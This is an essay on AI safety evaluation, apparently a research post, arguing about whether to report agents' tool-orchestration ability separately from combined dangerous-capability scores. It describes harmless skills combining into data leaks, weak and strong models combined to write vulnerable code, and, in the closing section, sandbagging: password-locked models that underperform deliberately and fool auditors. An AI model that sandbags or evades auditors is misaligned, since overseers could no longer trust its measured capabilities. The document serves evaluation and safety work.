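In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, asked whether researchers could split dangerous capabilities into "meaningful components that can be tracked separately", a question it took from a list of research priorities by Britain's AI Security Institute. Orchestration is an obvious candidate. But in the same call, Open Philanthropy says it prefers tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of more general precursors, so it ranks a cyberattack test above a programming test. Orchestration is an even more general precursor than programming, which is a reason to leave it out.

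### Tools that improve after the test

Better tools can improve a model cheaply after its developer has finished testing it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such improvements in terms of training computation. If a model trained with computation $C$ does as well with a tool as a model trained with computation $C'$ does without it, then

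$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

One example from Davidson and colleagues is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of facts and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computation to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training computation. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and put little weight on any single estimate, and these models are now old. But because this kind of training takes so little computation, far more people can improve a frontier model than can train one.

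They therefore suggested a safety buffer, similar to the safety margin METR later proposed. A commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that a model's most capable version doesn't exist yet when the model is released.

An orchestration score might help developers set the size of each model's buffer, and they would benefit from that help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25% for its explanation of how its assessments account for later enhancements, and asked for more detail on the forecasts behind its buffer. But researchers haven't yet shown that such a score predicts which models gain most from new tools.

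### Harmless tools and borrowed skill

Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent with one skill that reads files and another that sends data over the internet can leak a private file. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs among 651 skills from a public registry, each of which had passed inspection. Their scanner, which they designed to flag too much rather than too little, flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs. After checking a sample of 200 flagged matches by hand, they estimated that about 18% were real risks.

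This is a good reason to test tools in combination but a weaker reason to score orchestration, because the models' willingness mattered more than their ability. When the researchers asked directly for a harmful two-step action, Claude Haiku 4.5 made harmful tool calls in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the first step and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control that kept the request the same and varied the installed skills, compliance was highest with no skills installed. The request already spelled out what to do, so the models had little left to orchestrate.

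A weak model can also use a stronger model's skills. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a weak and a strong model together produced deliberately vulnerable code 43% of the time, although neither reached 4% alone. Testing each model separately would have missed this. An orchestration score for the weak model would also have missed it, because people, rather than the model, had decided in advance how to divide the work. A tester could catch this risk by making the stronger model available as a tool in the combined test.

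### Warning earlier and restricting tools

Another argument for a separate score is that orchestration might improve visibly before the combined result does. Suppose an attack takes ten steps. At each step the agent chooses the right tool with probability $p$ and uses it correctly with probability $q$, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is

$$(pq)^{10}.$$

If $q$ is 0.95, raising $p$ from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the success rate only from about 2% to 6%. Raising $p$ further, to 0.95, brings it to 36%. A tester who tracked $p$ would have expected the improvement. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so their success rates should rise more gradually.

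Counting the steps an agent completes would be simpler than reporting orchestration separately and would give much of the same warning. Open Philanthropy considers tests of separate subtasks useful for telling weak models apart, but it wants high scores to require an agent to identify the subtasks and chain them together unsupervised, which makes orchestration part of the main test. But a step count can't show whether $p$ or $q$ is limiting the agent, which matters because a new harness could quickly raise $p$.

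A breakdown could also help a developer decide whether to restrict a tool. If a model is dangerous only when it has a certain tool, withholding the tool might be enough. The tester can check this by rerunning the test without the tool, which measures tool gain and doesn't require an orchestration score. Orchestration matters if the model can build a replacement for the tool, because the restriction would then achieve little.

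### Why the combined result matters more

Harm to people comes from what the whole system does, whichever part was responsible. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends evaluating an agent's cyber capability together with the environment where it operates, including the agent's privileges and its routes to the outside network.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites preliminary experiments by OpenAI. Compared with OpenAI's research setup, a production harness and system prompt could cut models' measured propensity to break into systems outside a test's scope by more than 100-fold. The figure comes from one evaluation, so it isn't a general estimate of how much a harness improves safety. The production setup also offers no protection against someone who steals the model's weights and runs them in a different harness.

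Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make the same argument about alignment, or whether a system behaves as people intend. They write a deployed system's behavior as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is the surrounding software, including tools, and $C$ is the context of use. In their experiment, a prompt to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. The combined result should therefore come first in any report. But a tester who wants to know what happens when $S$ changes has to try more than one version of $S$, and a single combined score comes from only one.

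An orchestration score could also change with the set of tools an agent is given. Engländer and colleagues found that adding tools improved agents' task scores but made them less likely to investigate useful things they came across. The researchers suspect that an agent with a dedicated editing tool uses it immediately instead of looking around first. A tester should therefore publish the list of tools with the score and repeat the test with at least one other set of tools.

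### Does general ability already predict the result?

A separate orchestration score adds little if general ability already predicts how well an agent will do. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, each with two harnesses, on 54 benchmarks. A single factor explained most of the variation in scores. After allowing for differences between benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. When frontier models failed hard tasks, wrong facts and programming errors were among the main causes in every harness, which suggests that the models often lacked the base skills for the task.

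*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model when the models are about equally capable. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same harness, while switching harnesses changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. On a smaller programming benchmark, o4-mini's scores in two harnesses differed by nearly 48 points.

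These findings are compatible, because Shi and colleagues included models as small as GPT-5-nano, and comparing very unequal models makes the choice of model look more important. A developer usually has one model and needs to know whether it could cross a threshold. Even in Shi and colleagues' results, the gap between harnesses was 8.7 points out of 100, which could carry a model past a threshold it had missed by 5 points.

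### Cost and false reassurance

Shi and colleagues' experiment cost more than \$300,000 in computation, or about \$350 for each model and harness on each benchmark. A hard cyber test costs more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution to the Zero Energy range cost \$168, so three extra sets of 12 runs would cost about \$6,000, and more if failed runs lasted longer. A frontier developer can easily afford that. Staff time and secure computers are probably scarcer than money. Every extra run also gives a capable agent another chance to escape.

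A low orchestration score could also be worse than no score if a developer took it as proof that a model couldn't carry out an attack. Singer and colleagues' Incalmo toolkit did much of the orchestration for models that had failed with a command line. A low score should therefore never offset a high combined result. It should reduce the safety buffer only if the model also does badly when testers do the orchestration for it.

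Reporting orchestration separately often wouldn't change a model's capability classification. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship model, a cheaper one, and a third that is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and separate orchestration scores are unlikely to have changed that. The scores might have helped OpenAI choose safeguards, which it says it adapted to each model's capabilities.

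### An invented decision

Suppose a developer has two models and a policy that requires new safeguards when a model scores 60% on a dangerous capability test. All the figures here are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 40% | 30% |
| With today's tools | 50% | 50% |
| Tool gain | 10 points | 20 points |

Another company will release a better tool next month. Model B might seem more likely to reach 60% with it, because B has gained twice as much from tools so far. But there are several possible reasons for B's larger gain:

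- B may choose and combine tools better than A, and so may also do more with the new one.
- Today's tools may supply facts that A already knew, in which case B has caught up and may gain little more.
- A may handle tools badly, so that a better harness would help it more than B.

It's also possible that half the tasks are impossible with today's tools, whichever model uses them. Neither model could then score above 50%, and these scores couldn't show which would improve more with a better tool. The difference between their gains might even be due to chance. With one independent run per task in each condition, the tester would need about 365 tasks for a 10-point difference between the gains to exceed its margin of error.

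The best further test is to give both models the new tool. If it isn't available yet, a person or an answer key can supply the results that the tool is likely to return. Each model should do the test once choosing its own actions and once following a fixed plan that says which tool to call and when. Any of these outcomes would be consistent with the original scores:

| Outcome | A chooses | A follows the plan | B chooses | B follows the plan |
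|---|---|---|---|---|
| B uses the new tool well, and A needs help | 52% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| A benefits, and B lacks base task skill | 65% | 66% | 52% | 53% |
| The new tool adds little | 51% | 52% | 51% | 52% |

In the first outcome, B needs safeguards before the tool's release. A needs them before someone writes a harness that chooses for it. Writing one might take only weeks, so a cautious developer would protect both models. In the second outcome, a developer who had relied on the gains would have prepared safeguards for the wrong model. In the third, neither model needs new safeguards yet. An imitation of the tool that returns perfect answers will make the real tool look better than it is, so a score below 60% is more informative than one above it.

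The original scores are enough to determine whether withholding tools would bring a model below a given threshold. If the threshold were 35%, both models would exceed it with today's tools, but only B would fall below it without them.

### What a report could contain

A report could begin with the combined result, which is the model's score on the dangerous task with the best available tools and harness. The developer compares this score with its threshold. Under its current framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a Critical threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

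Four further scores could help a developer choose safeguards and decide when to test again:

| Score | How to get it | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Combined result | Best available tools and harness | Whether the model has crossed the threshold |
| Without tools | The same tasks, as far as the model can do them in text | Whether withholding tools could bring it back below the threshold |
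| With supplied tools | A published list of ordinary tools, with the model choosing among them | Whether it crosses a threshold meant for attackers with few resources |
| With a fixed plan | The same tools, in an order chosen by the testers | How large the safety buffer should be, and whether a new harness requires a retest |
| With tools the model must build | A harmless task with one necessary tool missing | Whether restricting a tool would remain an effective safeguard |

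If a model scores 15 points higher with the fixed plan than when it chooses for itself, a better harness could plausibly raise its score by at least that much. If the two scores are equal, the plan may have removed no obstacle, or it may be a poor plan. Testers should therefore write the plan with someone who knows the subject and try it on several models. The no-tools score means little for a network attack, which a model can't carry out in text, so a test of the required knowledge would be more useful.

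In the building test, an agent might have to recover a document from a toy network whose computers use an invented message format. No supplied program can read the format, so the agent must write one that can. Harmless stand-ins like this are useful because models often refuse dangerous tasks (three models refused ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion task every time) and because developers can publish the results without helping an attacker. Testers could also use stand-ins to compare supplied tools with a fixed plan. They would first have to check, on older models, that stand-in scores predict scores on the dangerous task.

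A test that requires the agent to build a tool measures whether it can, but not whether it would do so unprompted. A report could therefore include a second version of the test in which building a tool is helpful but optional, as in the locked-door game of Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues.

Developers could add these scores to existing formats. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, created because developers' reports vary so much in the details they give. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to compare three reports. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* proposes a versioned record of which model ran in which harness, including any changes the agent made to its own tools during a run. Vishwarupe and colleagues' reporting template allows "not measured" as an answer, which is better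 than pressing developers to publish a score they don't trust.

### Models that hold back

These scores are reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, as one of its research categories. Sandbagging on orchestration might be easy, because omitting one tool call can break a whole chain and looks like an ordinary mistake.

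Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five versions of Llama 3.3. Two would underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest. After studying the models' answers and internal activity, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

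Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. One correct demonstration of the test task restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement after training is weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that testers have to judge sandbagging against an ability they may not know. Models that sandbag without being trained to may also be harder to restore than these password-locked ones.

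Demonstrations of tasks on which the models had not been sandbagging didn't restore their performance on the tasks where they had. Training a model on harmless stand-ins may therefore fail to bring out what it can do on the dangerous task. Stand-ins could still give testers reason to suspect sandbagging if a model combines tools well on a harmless task but badly on a dangerous one with similar steps. However, the model could also be quietly refusing, or the dangerous task could be harder in a way the testers missed.

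A model may also leave a tool unused without meaning to mislead. The largest Qwen3.5 model in Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues' long-division test found the working tool far more often when the prompt said one existed. Testers could report results both with such a hint, which matter more for assessing misuse, and without it, which matter more for assessing harm a model might cause unprompted.

Ignoring a tool is sometimes the right choice. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suggest having the model estimate its chance of succeeding without a tool before it chooses whether to use one. If the estimate is accurate and the model still skips a tool it needs, it probably chose badly despite knowing its limits. However, a sandbagging model could give a false estimate.
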